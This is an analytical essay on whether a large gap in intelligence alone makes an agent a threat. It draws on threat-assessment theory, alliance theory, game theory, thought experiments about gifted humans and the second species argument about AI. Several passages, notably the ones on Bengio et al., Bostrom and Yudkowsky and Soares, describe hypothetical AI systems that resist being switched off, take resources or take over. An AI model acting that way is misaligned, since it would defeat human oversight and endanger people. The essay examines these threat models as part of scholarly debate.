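# Does a large gap in intelligence by itself make an agent a strategic threat?

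## What the question asks: intelligence, power, intent and threat

The gap argument is the claim that a large enough difference in intelligence makes the more intelligent agent a threat, whatever else is true of it. An agent is anything that acts to bring about goals, such as a person, company, state or artificial intelligence (AI) system. A capability gap is a large difference in cognitive ability between two agents or groups. The argument matters today mainly because of AI. Many people who worry about advanced AI start from the observation that it may become far more intelligent than any human, and some treat that observation as most of the case for worrying.

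The game-playing program AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human champion, yet it endangers nobody. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) ask why in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. Perhaps AlphaZero is not intelligent enough, or perhaps its intelligence is too narrow, since a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. One could also answer that it has no goal that humans obstruct, and no means of acting on the world if it had one. Each explanation implies that something different would have to change before a more capable system became dangerous.

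In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could build even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later writers expanded on that condition. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the usual argument for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be disastrous for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. The argument that an intelligence gap alone makes an agent a threat relies only on the third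 step and leaves out the two about goals.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Some of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". In one sense, it means skill at cognitive tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes as the mainstream view a statement signed by 52 experts, which lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. IQ tests measure something of this kind in people.

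In the other sense, intelligence is success. Legg and Hutter, two AI researchers, compared dozens of definitions and distilled them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus. Legg and Hutter also gave it a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. No term stands for memory, reasoning or any other ability. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and allow that quite different ones, including some that humans lack, might produce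 the same effect.

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, the gap argument is nearly true by definition. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes despite others' resistance, by whatever means. Some of those environments contain people who resist, so an agent that achieves its goals across the whole range already has power. Calling an agent vastly more intelligent than humanity therefore implies that it would usually get its way over human objections. The only other premise the argument needs is that the agent has a goal to which humans would object.

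Under this definition, "intelligence" no longer means what tests measure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) complains in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter see a similar difficulty with animals, since bacteria might rank highest if success were measured by survival or number of offspring. The usual mistake is to gather evidence about intelligence in one sense and draw conclusions about it in the other. A system that outscores every mathematician has shown a gap in cognitive skill, but whether it could prevail against a government is a separate empirical question. A capability gap, as defined above, is a gap in cognitive skill, and its connection with power needs evidence.

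Müller and Cannon find a different ambiguity in the standard argument about AI. In their view, the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control assumes general intelligence like a person's, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. They find the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If they are right, the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses and do not together support the conclusion. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) agrees that their reconstruction captures an important part of how researchers in the field think, but defends the argument against their objection. Much of this dispute is about motive, specifically whether a very capable agent that examined its goals would end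 up with better ones, and a definition of intelligence cannot answer that question.

### Capability and intent

Defence analysts have long worked with a rule that puts motive and ability side by side. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because Singer multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either is zero, however large the other. Had he added them, a state with a huge army and no hostile intent would still rate as a serious threat. Singer wanted states to hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced their capability. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat instead disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, which removed the intent and left the capability.

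This does not by itself refute the gap argument. If one agent is a thousand times as capable as another, it needs only a thousandth of the intent to yield the same product, so a defender of the argument needs only a little ill will or a small conflict of aims. The formula also treats capability and intent as separate inputs, but capability may increase intent, because an agent that could easily take what it wants has more reason to consider taking it. Both terms are also estimates, since Singer was describing how threatening a rival looks, and an observer who cannot tell what a stranger intends may well assume a high value to be safe. Greenhough calls the rule a "quasi-formula", which is fair, since nobody has units for either quantity.

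The study of international relations has its own version of the gap argument. According to balance-of-power theory, states ally against whichever state is strongest. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known modern exponent, wrote in 1979 that secondary states join the weaker side because "it is the stronger side that threatens them." Stephen Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, replied that states ally against the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful one. Walt named four sources of threat:

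- aggregate power, meaning a state's total resources, such as its population and economy;
- geographic proximity;
- offensive capability;
- aggressive intentions, as other states perceive them.

Both world wars fit Walt's account better than Waltz's. Before the United States entered the First World War, Britain, France and Russia together had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. In both cases the stronger coalition formed against the weaker side, and Walt argues that this was because Germany's aggression made it more dangerous. The early Cold War followed the same pattern. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet the alliance that formed around the United States was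 much richer than the Soviet one.

These cases count against the idea that superior strength is enough to make a state look threatening, though power is still one of the factors on Walt's list. They may be a poor guide to a gap so wide that the weaker side could not resist at all, because they involve margins of two or four to one between states run by human beings, each able to hurt the other badly. Intelligence is not on Walt's list, so it would have to work through the factors that are, for example by speeding up the invention of weapons or economic growth.

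### What makes a threat strategic

A strategic threat is an agent that can do serious harm, has some reason to do it, and plans around the other side's responses. The third condition excludes natural hazards such as floods, because a river doesn't plan a way around a raised levee as a burglar does when he finds a new lock on the door and tries the window.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with three bridges. One is safe, one has falling rocks that kill 10% of those who cross, and one has cobras that kill 20%. A traveller who faces only these hazards takes the safe bridge. A fugitive must also consider an armed pursuer waiting on the far bank, who can watch only one bridge. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the pursuer will be there. That makes the bridge with the rocks better, but the pursuer can work that out too, and the reasoning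 continues without end.

The fugitive's best option is to choose a bridge at random, with odds that leave the pursuer nothing to gain by favouring any one bridge. If the pursuer only wants the fugitive dead, those odds are about 30% for the safe bridge, 33% for the rocks and 37% for the cobras. The fugitive then survives about 60% of the time, whereas a traveller with no pursuer could take the safe bridge and be certain to survive. The fugitive is most likely to choose the most dangerous bridge, which would make no sense if the rocks and cobras were the only threats.

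A fugitive who keeps to those odds has a 60% chance of escaping any pursuer, even one of unlimited intelligence, as long as the pursuer cannot learn the outcome of the draw. This limit on what superior reasoning can achieve depends on both sides knowing every available move. A pursuer who thought of a move the fugitive had not, such as hiring a second gunman, would overcome the limit, and one would expect a much more capable opponent to find such moves.

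Danger can also come from the relationship between two sides, because each acts on what it expects the other to do. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which human authorities choose whether to trust an AI system or shut it down first, and the system chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Under some payoffs the game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Both sides keep the peace in one and attack in the other, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Thomas Hobbes made the same basic point in the seventeenth century when he argued that two people need not be wicked to strike first if each suspects that the other might.

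### Three readings of "alone"

People who disagree about whether a capability gap is dangerous "by itself" often have different claims in mind. The strongest claim is that a large enough gap makes the more able agent a threat whatever it wants. One counterexample is enough to refute this as a general rule, and there are many. Parents are far more capable than their infants, and most are their infants' main protectors. Grace's example is that elephants do not rule over gnats. Someone could reply that these gaps are too small or too narrow to count, but they would need to explain why a larger gap would make the agent's wishes irrelevant.

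A more careful version of the argument adds self-interest. The agent has no malice, but it needs to survive and hold resources to pursue its own aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to an AI system that seeks to preserve itself. Because people could switch the system off, it might be rational for it to end its dependence on them and then make sure they could never switch it off. The paper adds that deals between humans tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and that this balance might not exist between people and a sufficiently capable machine.

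*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that conflicting objectives can be enough to create a threat without hatred, but stresses that this doesn't mean every capable system must seek power or resist intervention. Grace argues that taking over the world would help a little with nearly any goal, including finding romance, but is so difficult and takes so many resources that it almost never makes sense for humans as a step towards one. A wider intelligence gap makes a takeover easier. The argument that an agent would take over out of self-interest depends on whether it becomes easy enough to be worthwhile, and on present evidence nobody can say how large a gap that would require, or whether any gap would be enough.

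The weakest claim is that the gap in intelligence is the largest of several causes of danger. Counterexamples do not refute this claim, because it allows for exceptions. Testing it means comparing how much the danger changes when only ability changes with how much it changes when motive, allies, money or legal standing changes instead. Someone can accept this claim and still think that a very capable agent with good aims is safe.

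### Size, change and uncertainty

The size of an intelligence gap, how fast it is changing and uncertainty about its size can each cause alarm without the others. The gap between adults and young children is large but familiar, and it closes predictably as the children grow up. The gap between people and AI systems is changing, and nobody can measure it well.

The best-known attempt is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a given model should succeed half the time. METR (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months if growth is exponential, but the data are also compatible with other curves.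 METR found that an exponential fits much better than a straight line and has seen no sign of slowing, though it notes that a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential at first.

The size of the gap is also hard to measure. The upper end of METR's time horizon range for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, was 2.3 times the central estimate, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A model's abilities are also uneven, which a single number does not show. On tasks near the limit of its ability, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Outside software, METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

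Poor measurement can itself be dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. They treat fear of a power shift (an expected change over time in which side would win a conflict) as a separate danger. A state that expects a rival to pull far ahead may be quick to act in a crisis, even if its fear of a first strike is unjustified. Either danger could arise between two states whose AI systems were in fact equally capable.

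## The thought experiment of very capable humans

Some people are far more intelligent than most, and hardly anybody fears them for it. They are a convenient test of the gap argument because they have superior ability without the strangeness that AI systems may have. Writers have considered one physicist, all the clever people in a society, a nation of 50 million, and people whose intelligence has been deliberately raised. They reach different conclusions, largely because their versions of the test differ in more than intelligence.

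### One genius

In an internet forum exchange about AI, a sceptic asked how much more intelligent than people a machine would have to be before it was dangerous. The physicist Stephen Hawking was much more intelligent than the sceptic, who did not worry about Hawking's existence and in fact thought it a very good thing. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski uses Hawking to make a different point. In a talk summarised in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), he observes that for all his brilliance Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. The gap between a physicist and a cat is enormous, and it confers no power of persuasion at all. (Most owners get the cat to the vet anyway, with a towel, so the example says more about the limits of talk than about the limits of power.)

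Hawking is a good counterexample to the claim that every large gap in intelligence creates a threat. But his case is little help in judging how much the gap contributes to a threat, because many other facts about him kept him harmless, and any one of them might have been enough. He was one man, almost completely paralysed by motor neurone disease. He depended on nurses and colleagues, lived under the same laws as his neighbours and had no quarrel with them.

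Very capable people can be a threat when they have a motive to do harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei thinks such people are rare because ability and motive may be negatively correlated in humans. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. If he is right, clever people seem safe partly because of the lives that cleverness usually brings them, and there is less reason to think an agent with the same ability but without that kind of life would be safe.

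Despite his own example, Hawking saw danger in greater intelligence, whether in machines or in humans. In answers reported in the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), he said that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence", and compared humanity to an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric project. He said the trouble comes when a very competent system has goals that are not aligned with ours. In his last book, according to The Washington Times (2018), he predicted that gene-edited "superhumans" would soon enough replace everyone else.

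### Clever people as a group

The next version of the thought experiment is about clever people as a class, because a single genius has no allies. Matthew Barnett (2024) proposed it in a comment on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Barnett writes that smart people could in principle unite and defeat everyone else, but that they don't think of themselves as a group. Their motives and interests vary, and an alliance of smart people would do little to advance most of those interests. Barnett adopts the economist Robin Hanson's conclusion that AI systems may not form a united front against humans either, and that future struggles for power will probably divide the world along lines other than humans against AI.

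According to the comment, such plots are also hard to organise because a conspirator has to tell others about the plan, and anyone who hears of it may disagree and expose it. The same would hold for an AI system trying to recruit other AI systems. A system that humans had trained to catch deception would have no strong reason to join the deceivers just because they were also machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) had made a similar point about height. The tallest 90% of the population could, in principle, kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they do not. Bostrom credits laws and institutions, which work without everyone having equal abilities. It is easier to believe that the tall could win than that the clever could in Barnett's example, because the tall outnumber the short nine to one. The clever are a minority who would have to win through intelligence,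 and Barnett gives no argument that they could.

People have organised slaughter around religion, language and race, but hardly ever around height or test scores. The usual reply to Barnett is that the division between humans and machines may be more like race or religion than like test scores. European colonists fought each other for centuries and still took land from the peoples they found, without any grand alliance. A reader, Nick K., replied that the reassuring picture assumes many AI systems with reliably good aims, and that without them the outcome for humans might be the same whether or not the machines united. The example of clever people supports Barnett only if the difference between humans and machines turns out to matter as little to alliances as IQ does now.

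### A country of geniuses

Amodei takes the clever people out of society and gives them a state of their own. His essay, which appeared on 26 January 2026, asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a "country of geniuses" materialises somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has 50 million people, roughly the population of Spain, and each is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. Because AI systems can work much faster than humans, the country takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, so it gets through about a decade of thinking in a year. Amodei would have the adviser worry about five things:

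- the country's intentions, and whether it could dominate the world by military or other means;
- terrorists or other outsiders who might use its people to cause destruction, if those people simply follow instructions;
- a dictator or company that might have built the country and could use it to seize power;
- mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth, even if the country only trades peacefully;
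- instability from the speed at which its inventions change the world.

He thinks a competent official would call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century", and possibly the most serious ever.

Amodei writes that the country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he calls that "if" the key question. He lets the geniuses' motives range from completely obedient to strange and alien, and he rejects the view that advanced AI will inevitably seek power. His claim is narrower than the version the journalist Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, in which such brainpower would put the world at risk "merely by existing". That version is roughly the gap argument.

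Still, the adviser warns of a threat before finding out what the country wants, as Singer's formula for perceived threat would predict for a capability this large.

Of the dangers Amodei lists, only a takeover by the country itself depends on the geniuses having bad aims. Terrorists and dictators could misuse a perfectly obedient population, and unemployment and instability could happen without anyone's ill will. These other dangers don't support the gap argument, because they don't make the geniuses themselves a strategic threat. An economic shock is a hazard like a flood, and in the cases of misuse, the strategic threat is the terrorist or dictator who uses the geniuses as a weapon. Amodei makes a good case that so much new capability would be dangerous, but his description leaves open whether the country itself would be an adversary.

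Amodei argues that democracies should develop powerful AI before autocracies do, especially China. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that autocracy is an internal characteristic that mainly harms a country's own people. It argues that outsiders should ask whether a country threatens others beyond its borders, and concludes that the United States is more dangerous than China by that test.

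Intelligence is also an internal characteristic, so by the same test a brilliant but peaceable nation would not be a threat. But the test would be hard to apply to Amodei's country. Current Affairs judges aggression by past conduct, such as invasions and the overthrow of governments, and a country that has just appeared has none. The adviser could wait to see how the country behaved, but that is a poor plan because it thinks ten times as fast.

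### Raising human intelligence on purpose

People with enhanced intelligence would widen the gap while remaining human, at least at first. Some writers fear them for much the same reasons others fear AI. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, whom Bostrom quotes, wanted to treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. They expected that a "posthuman" species would regard ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans would consider striking first. Bostrom expects a continuum of differently enhanced people instead of two species, and thinks existing institutions could absorb them. But he sets aside the case of beings so capable that one or a handful could take over the planet, and says whoever made such a being would have a duty to ensure that it had humane inclinations.

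The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but objects to the radical kind, which would raise people's abilities beyond those of anyone born without it. Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) of Agar's *Humanity's End* explains that the difference in ability between posthumans and humans might be like that between humans and chimpanzees, which could make moral reciprocity impossible. Posthumans with very long lives to protect would also have good reason to run medical experiments on people with ordinary lifespans. This is close to arguing that the gap alone makes posthumans a threat, except that Agar also stresses the lack of evidence that they would share our values. If he is right, people who became far more capable than the rest of us would not stay like us for long.

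Surprisingly, some of the people most afraid of superhuman AI want to create smarter humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defend the idea in *Why would making humans smarter help?* on the book's website. They want to make some researchers one or two steps smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann, hoping these people could work out how to make AI safe. They write that humans come "pre-aligned", that the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions.

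The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and previously spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep AI from destroying humanity. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written as tsvibt (2025), he starts with Bostrom's "reversal test". He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so raising it would probably help.

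He also argues that if everyone has access to the technology, the law-abiding majority becomes better at restraining the few who deviate. He adds that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next.

Benson-Tilsen has also argued against his own position. His *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason he can find why raising people's intelligence by 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius, might make matters worse. He does not believe many of these reasons, though some give him pause. Several concern what work the new geniuses would do. Extra intelligence may help AI research much more than regulation, because AI research depends heavily on difficult ideas, while regulation depends more on persuasion and time.

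The remaining objections bear more directly on the gap:

- Society would have little experience of such people, and so would be worse at teaching them its values, noticing when they were lying or mistaken, and punishing them.
- The first generation might form a close community whose members failed to check one another's mistakes.
- The technology might make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

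The worry about a close community qualifies Barnett's argument. Clever people today have little else in common, but a few thousand given the same treatment in the same years might well see themselves as a group. The worry about inexperience is an answer to the reversal test. Institutions have adapted to people as they are, so the present level of intelligence may be the safest for now.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen propose creating people far cleverer than the rest, which they could not happily do if they believed that a large gap makes an agent dangerous whatever it wants. They evidently think that shared human motives matter a great deal. But their proposal does not show that the size of the gap is unimportant, because they keep the gap small. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that enhanced researchers would not have to become "vast superintelligences". They want the increase to be slow,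 the candidates visibly altruistic and the institution around them well designed, and even then they find it reasonable to worry about a power grab. They also believe the alternative is extinction, which would make a fairly risky plan attractive, although they regard modest enhancement as beneficial in its own right.

The Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports Benson-Tilsen's remark that if something is smarter than you, you cannot necessarily tell what is dangerous. He was talking about machines, but the reasoning would apply just as well to a person. He and the others seem to assume that people can guess a good deal about what another human wants, even one whose ideas they cannot follow.

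### Separating the gap from the strangeness

These examples differ in the size of the gap and in how familiar the more capable agent is. Here, an agent is familiar if people know from long experience what agents of its kind want and how they behave. Combining a small or large gap with a familiar or unfamiliar agent gives four cases.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **No large gap** | Ordinary neighbours | Unfamiliar equals, such as alien visitors no cleverer than we are |
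| **Large gap** | Gifted humans | Far more capable AI |

Comparing ordinary neighbours with gifted humans shows the effect of a gap in intelligence, because ability changes while familiarity stays the same. Comparing alien visitors of ordinary human ability with far more capable AI also shows this effect, because both are unfamiliar. The effect of unfamiliarity appears when ability stays the same, as it does between neighbours and those alien visitors, or between gifted humans and AI. People who ask whether AI is frightening usually compare neighbours directly with AI, which changes both ability and familiarity, so they cannot tell which is responsible.

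The Hawking example belongs in the left-hand column, among familiar agents, where the gap in intelligence seems to add very little danger. The same gap could add much more in the right-hand column, among unfamiliar agents, if threat depends on capability multiplied by intent. Suppose a gifted agent is ten times as capable as an ordinary one, and people estimate a stranger's hostility at twenty times a neighbour's. If the neighbour scores 1, the gifted human scores 10, the unfamiliar equal 20 and the AI 200. The gap then adds 9 points among familiar agents and 180 among unfamiliar ones. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the sceptic could be right that Hawking's intelligence added little danger and still be wrong about AI.

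Unfamiliar equals get the least attention of the four, though history has many examples. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, neither the Spaniards nor the Aztecs had an advantage in intelligence, but the meeting was still a catastrophe for the Aztecs. Strangers can be dangerous without a gap in intelligence if they have weapons, diseases or allies that the other side lacks.

Unfamiliarity also covers many kinds of difference, and Carlsmith points out in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that only some of them justify fear. He gives the example of Bob, who, unlike most people, doesn't mind murder. Other differences, such as being made of silicon, are not in themselves reasons for fear. Hanson disputes whether AI will be unfamiliar, because he expects people to design AI systems to think and act roughly like humans so that they can fill human jobs. Carlsmith replies that fitting into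 the human economy does not guarantee having human values.

The bottom row also has a practical flaw. Comparing gifted humans with AI isolates the effect of unfamiliarity only if both are equally far above the rest of us in intelligence, and no living human is as far above average as the machines in these arguments. The gap between Hawking and the forum sceptic may be tiny by comparison. Bostrom's planet-conquering individual would be a fairer match, and even Bostrom, who defends enhancement, would want proof of that person's character first.

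Amodei's country seems to solve this problem, since its people surpass every living human. But it also replaces Hawking with 50 million geniuses who think ten times as fast and live in a separate state, outside the laws and relationships that bound him to everyone else. Speed might count as part of the intelligence gap, since quick thinking is a cognitive ability, but the size of the population and its separateness do not.

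Changing these features one at a time gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. If 50 million people of ordinary ability appeared overnight with their own government and unknown intentions, a security adviser would surely want to know immediately. If Spain's existing population became geniuses overnight, with their families, treaties and debts intact, Portugal would have some reason to worry, though probably less than if strangers had taken their place. If 50 million geniuses were born over several decades to families around the world, most governments would probably treat them as a matter of education policy.

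## The view that a large enough gap is itself the threat

Defenders of the gap argument usually compare species, because no person is as far above other people in intelligence as AI may become. Humans are more intelligent than any other animal, and the survival of many other animals now depends on what humans decide. Defenders argue that if machines were as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, we should expect our survival to depend on what the machines decide.

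### Gorillas, chimpanzees and machines

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this worry the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. He observes that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them, and he assumes they would strongly disapprove. Russell finds the same fear in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where people ban machines to avoid becoming to them what animals are to people. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler when he predicted that thinking machines would at some stage take control.

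Nick Bostrom made this argument using chimpanzees in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* Pound for pound, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on humans than on the chimpanzees themselves. Bostrom thinks the mental differences responsible must be fairly minor, because only 250,000 generations separate us from our last common ancestor, too few for complicated new machinery to evolve. He concludes that further changes of that size could have enormous consequences.

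Bostrom also answered the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. He argued that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch off humanity, and that humans have an off switch of a kind, which he demonstrated by pretending to choke. They failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent machine would do this much better than we do. This ability to anticipate and plan is what makes a threat strategic, and it is the part of the argument that depends most directly on intelligence.

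*AI risk*, an explainer on the internet forum LessWrong, has one of the bluntest statements of the view. It attributes the difference between a few hundred thousand chimpanzees with wooden tools and several billion humans with heavy industry to some extra neurons. It says extreme intelligence would give an AI system its power "and hence make it dangerous". It then qualifies this by saying that a powerful system with harmless goals need not be dangerous, but claims that most goals become dangerous once a system has enough power. A sufficiently powerful spam filter, for instance, could reduce spam by having all the spammers killed.

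The most forceful recent case for this view is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes, and call a mind more general if it can do both across a wider range of subjects. Humans have no claws, armour or poison, but their general intelligence took them to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares call human intelligence "the source of all our power" and ask what will happen when machines have more of it.

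Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to overtake us because brains are nowhere near the physical limits. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. If it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing, the transistor could still do the work of a million firings a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. A mind running that much faster than ours would hear a person speak about one word an hour. Growing and educating a human takes twenty years or more, but a trained AI system can be copied, and it could experiment on copies of itself to find improvements.

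Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even aliens with a billion extra years of thinking behind them could not beat us at tic-tac-toe, because a person can memorise perfect play. The same limit on what intelligence can gain helped the fugitive at the three bridges, but they think it protects people only in very small games.

The gap alone does not explain why the machines would harm us, and Yudkowsky and Soares give separate reasons. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the book's website, they argue that superintelligent machines would pursue ends nobody intended, and that taking the resources people live on would serve those ends better. They then argue that the machines would be capable of winning. They predict that AI systems will not hate us but will have strange preferences and pursue them until humans are extinct.

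### The premises of the second species argument

Many writers call this the second species argument: AI more intelligent than humans would displace us as humans displaced other animals. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), which Katja Grace mainly wrote, reduces it to three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours, humans will therefore lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
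3. AI will be that species.

This version is close to the pure gap argument, since it includes no premise about what the AI wants. But its second step, from losing control of the future to the future losing its value, holds only if whoever takes over wants something bad, or at least worthless, by human standards.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes the missing steps explicit. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, defends the argument in four premises. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities like a person's.) Ngo claims there is a significant chance, without a concerted effort to prevent it, that:

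1. people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans;
2. those systems will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals;
3. their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they conflict with what people want;
4. the development of such systems will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Only the first premise is about the size of the gap. The second is about agency and the third is about goals. The fourth is that the gap would give AIs power, but Ngo applies it to agents that already have misaligned goals. Even then, he thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well humans cooperate.

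In his conclusion, Ngo ranks the premises by how confident he is in each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He is most confident of the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident of the second. In other words, he is surer that very intelligent machines will exist, and that misaligned agents among them could take control, than that they will pursue large-scale goals at all. Ngo attaches no numbers, but suppose the probabilities in his order of confidence were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Multiplied together they give about 30%, so someone could find every premise likely and still think the argument probably fails. (A 30% chance of losing control of the future would still be terrible.)

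Ngo also qualifies the comparison with animals. He writes that humans needed their "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as their intelligence to succeed. A machine could be intelligent without having that drive.

Joe Carlsmith, who likes the argument, has an even shorter version: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. He admits that this is "very far from airtight logic" and uses it as an intuition pump, a quick way to get people to feel the force of an idea. One weakness is that he starts with a species that is more powerful, whereas AI Impacts and Ngo start with one that is more intelligent, so he takes for granted that intelligence will bring power.

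### Do cleverer animals dominate?

If intelligence generally brought dominance, we would expect more intelligent animals to dominate less intelligent ones, but they mostly don't. AI Impacts repeats Grace's point that elephants do not rule over insects, using moths as its example. A defender could answer that elephants and moths hardly compete for anything, so there is no conflict for the elephants to win.

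The view that a large enough gap in intelligence is itself a threat does not fit the case of chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post whose author disclaims any expertise, notes that chimpanzees share their range with leopards and lions, which quite often kill them. According to the post, the usual analogy to humans and other animals relies on a sample of one. Its author knows of no general tendency for the most intelligent animal in an area to control the others, or even to be safe from them.

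Other clever species have not come to dominate either. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens perform about as well as great apes. *Limits to Learning* argues that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes, though from very different branches of the tree of life, have all reached similar limits of intelligence; only humans have gone far beyond those limits.

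A graph of dominance against intelligence would therefore be roughly flat across the animal kingdom and then rise sharply at one point. That suggests a threshold below which extra intelligence is one useful trait among many, like speed or good eyesight, and above which a species can reshape the world. The forum post draws this conclusion and leaves open whether there is another threshold between humans and future AI. One jump is not enough evidence to determine whether there is another, or where it would be.

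AI Impacts also gives the example of a calculator, which is as harmless as AlphaZero although no human can match it at arithmetic. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article Russell adapted from his book, lists the calculator example among arguments that "hardly merit refutation". He is right that we can learn little about a machine with broad abilities from one narrow skill. But the example shows that defenders of the argument need to specify which abilities matter.

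In Russell's own example, chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, but this has not kept them in control of their future. So an AI system might not have to beat us at everything for us to lose control of ours, but we can't say what it would have to beat us at until we know what gave humans the advantage.

### The cultural explanation

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans became dominant because they learn from one another well enough for knowledge to accumulate over generations, not because of their individual intelligence. Each person therefore starts with tools and techniques that nobody could invent in a lifetime. He thinks better techniques then favoured people with larger brains and a greater talent for learning, who could take in still more, and that genes and culture have shaped each other in this way for more than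 a million years. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) quotes him as saying that this capacity for culture was a specialised product of natural selection rather than "a byproduct of intelligence".

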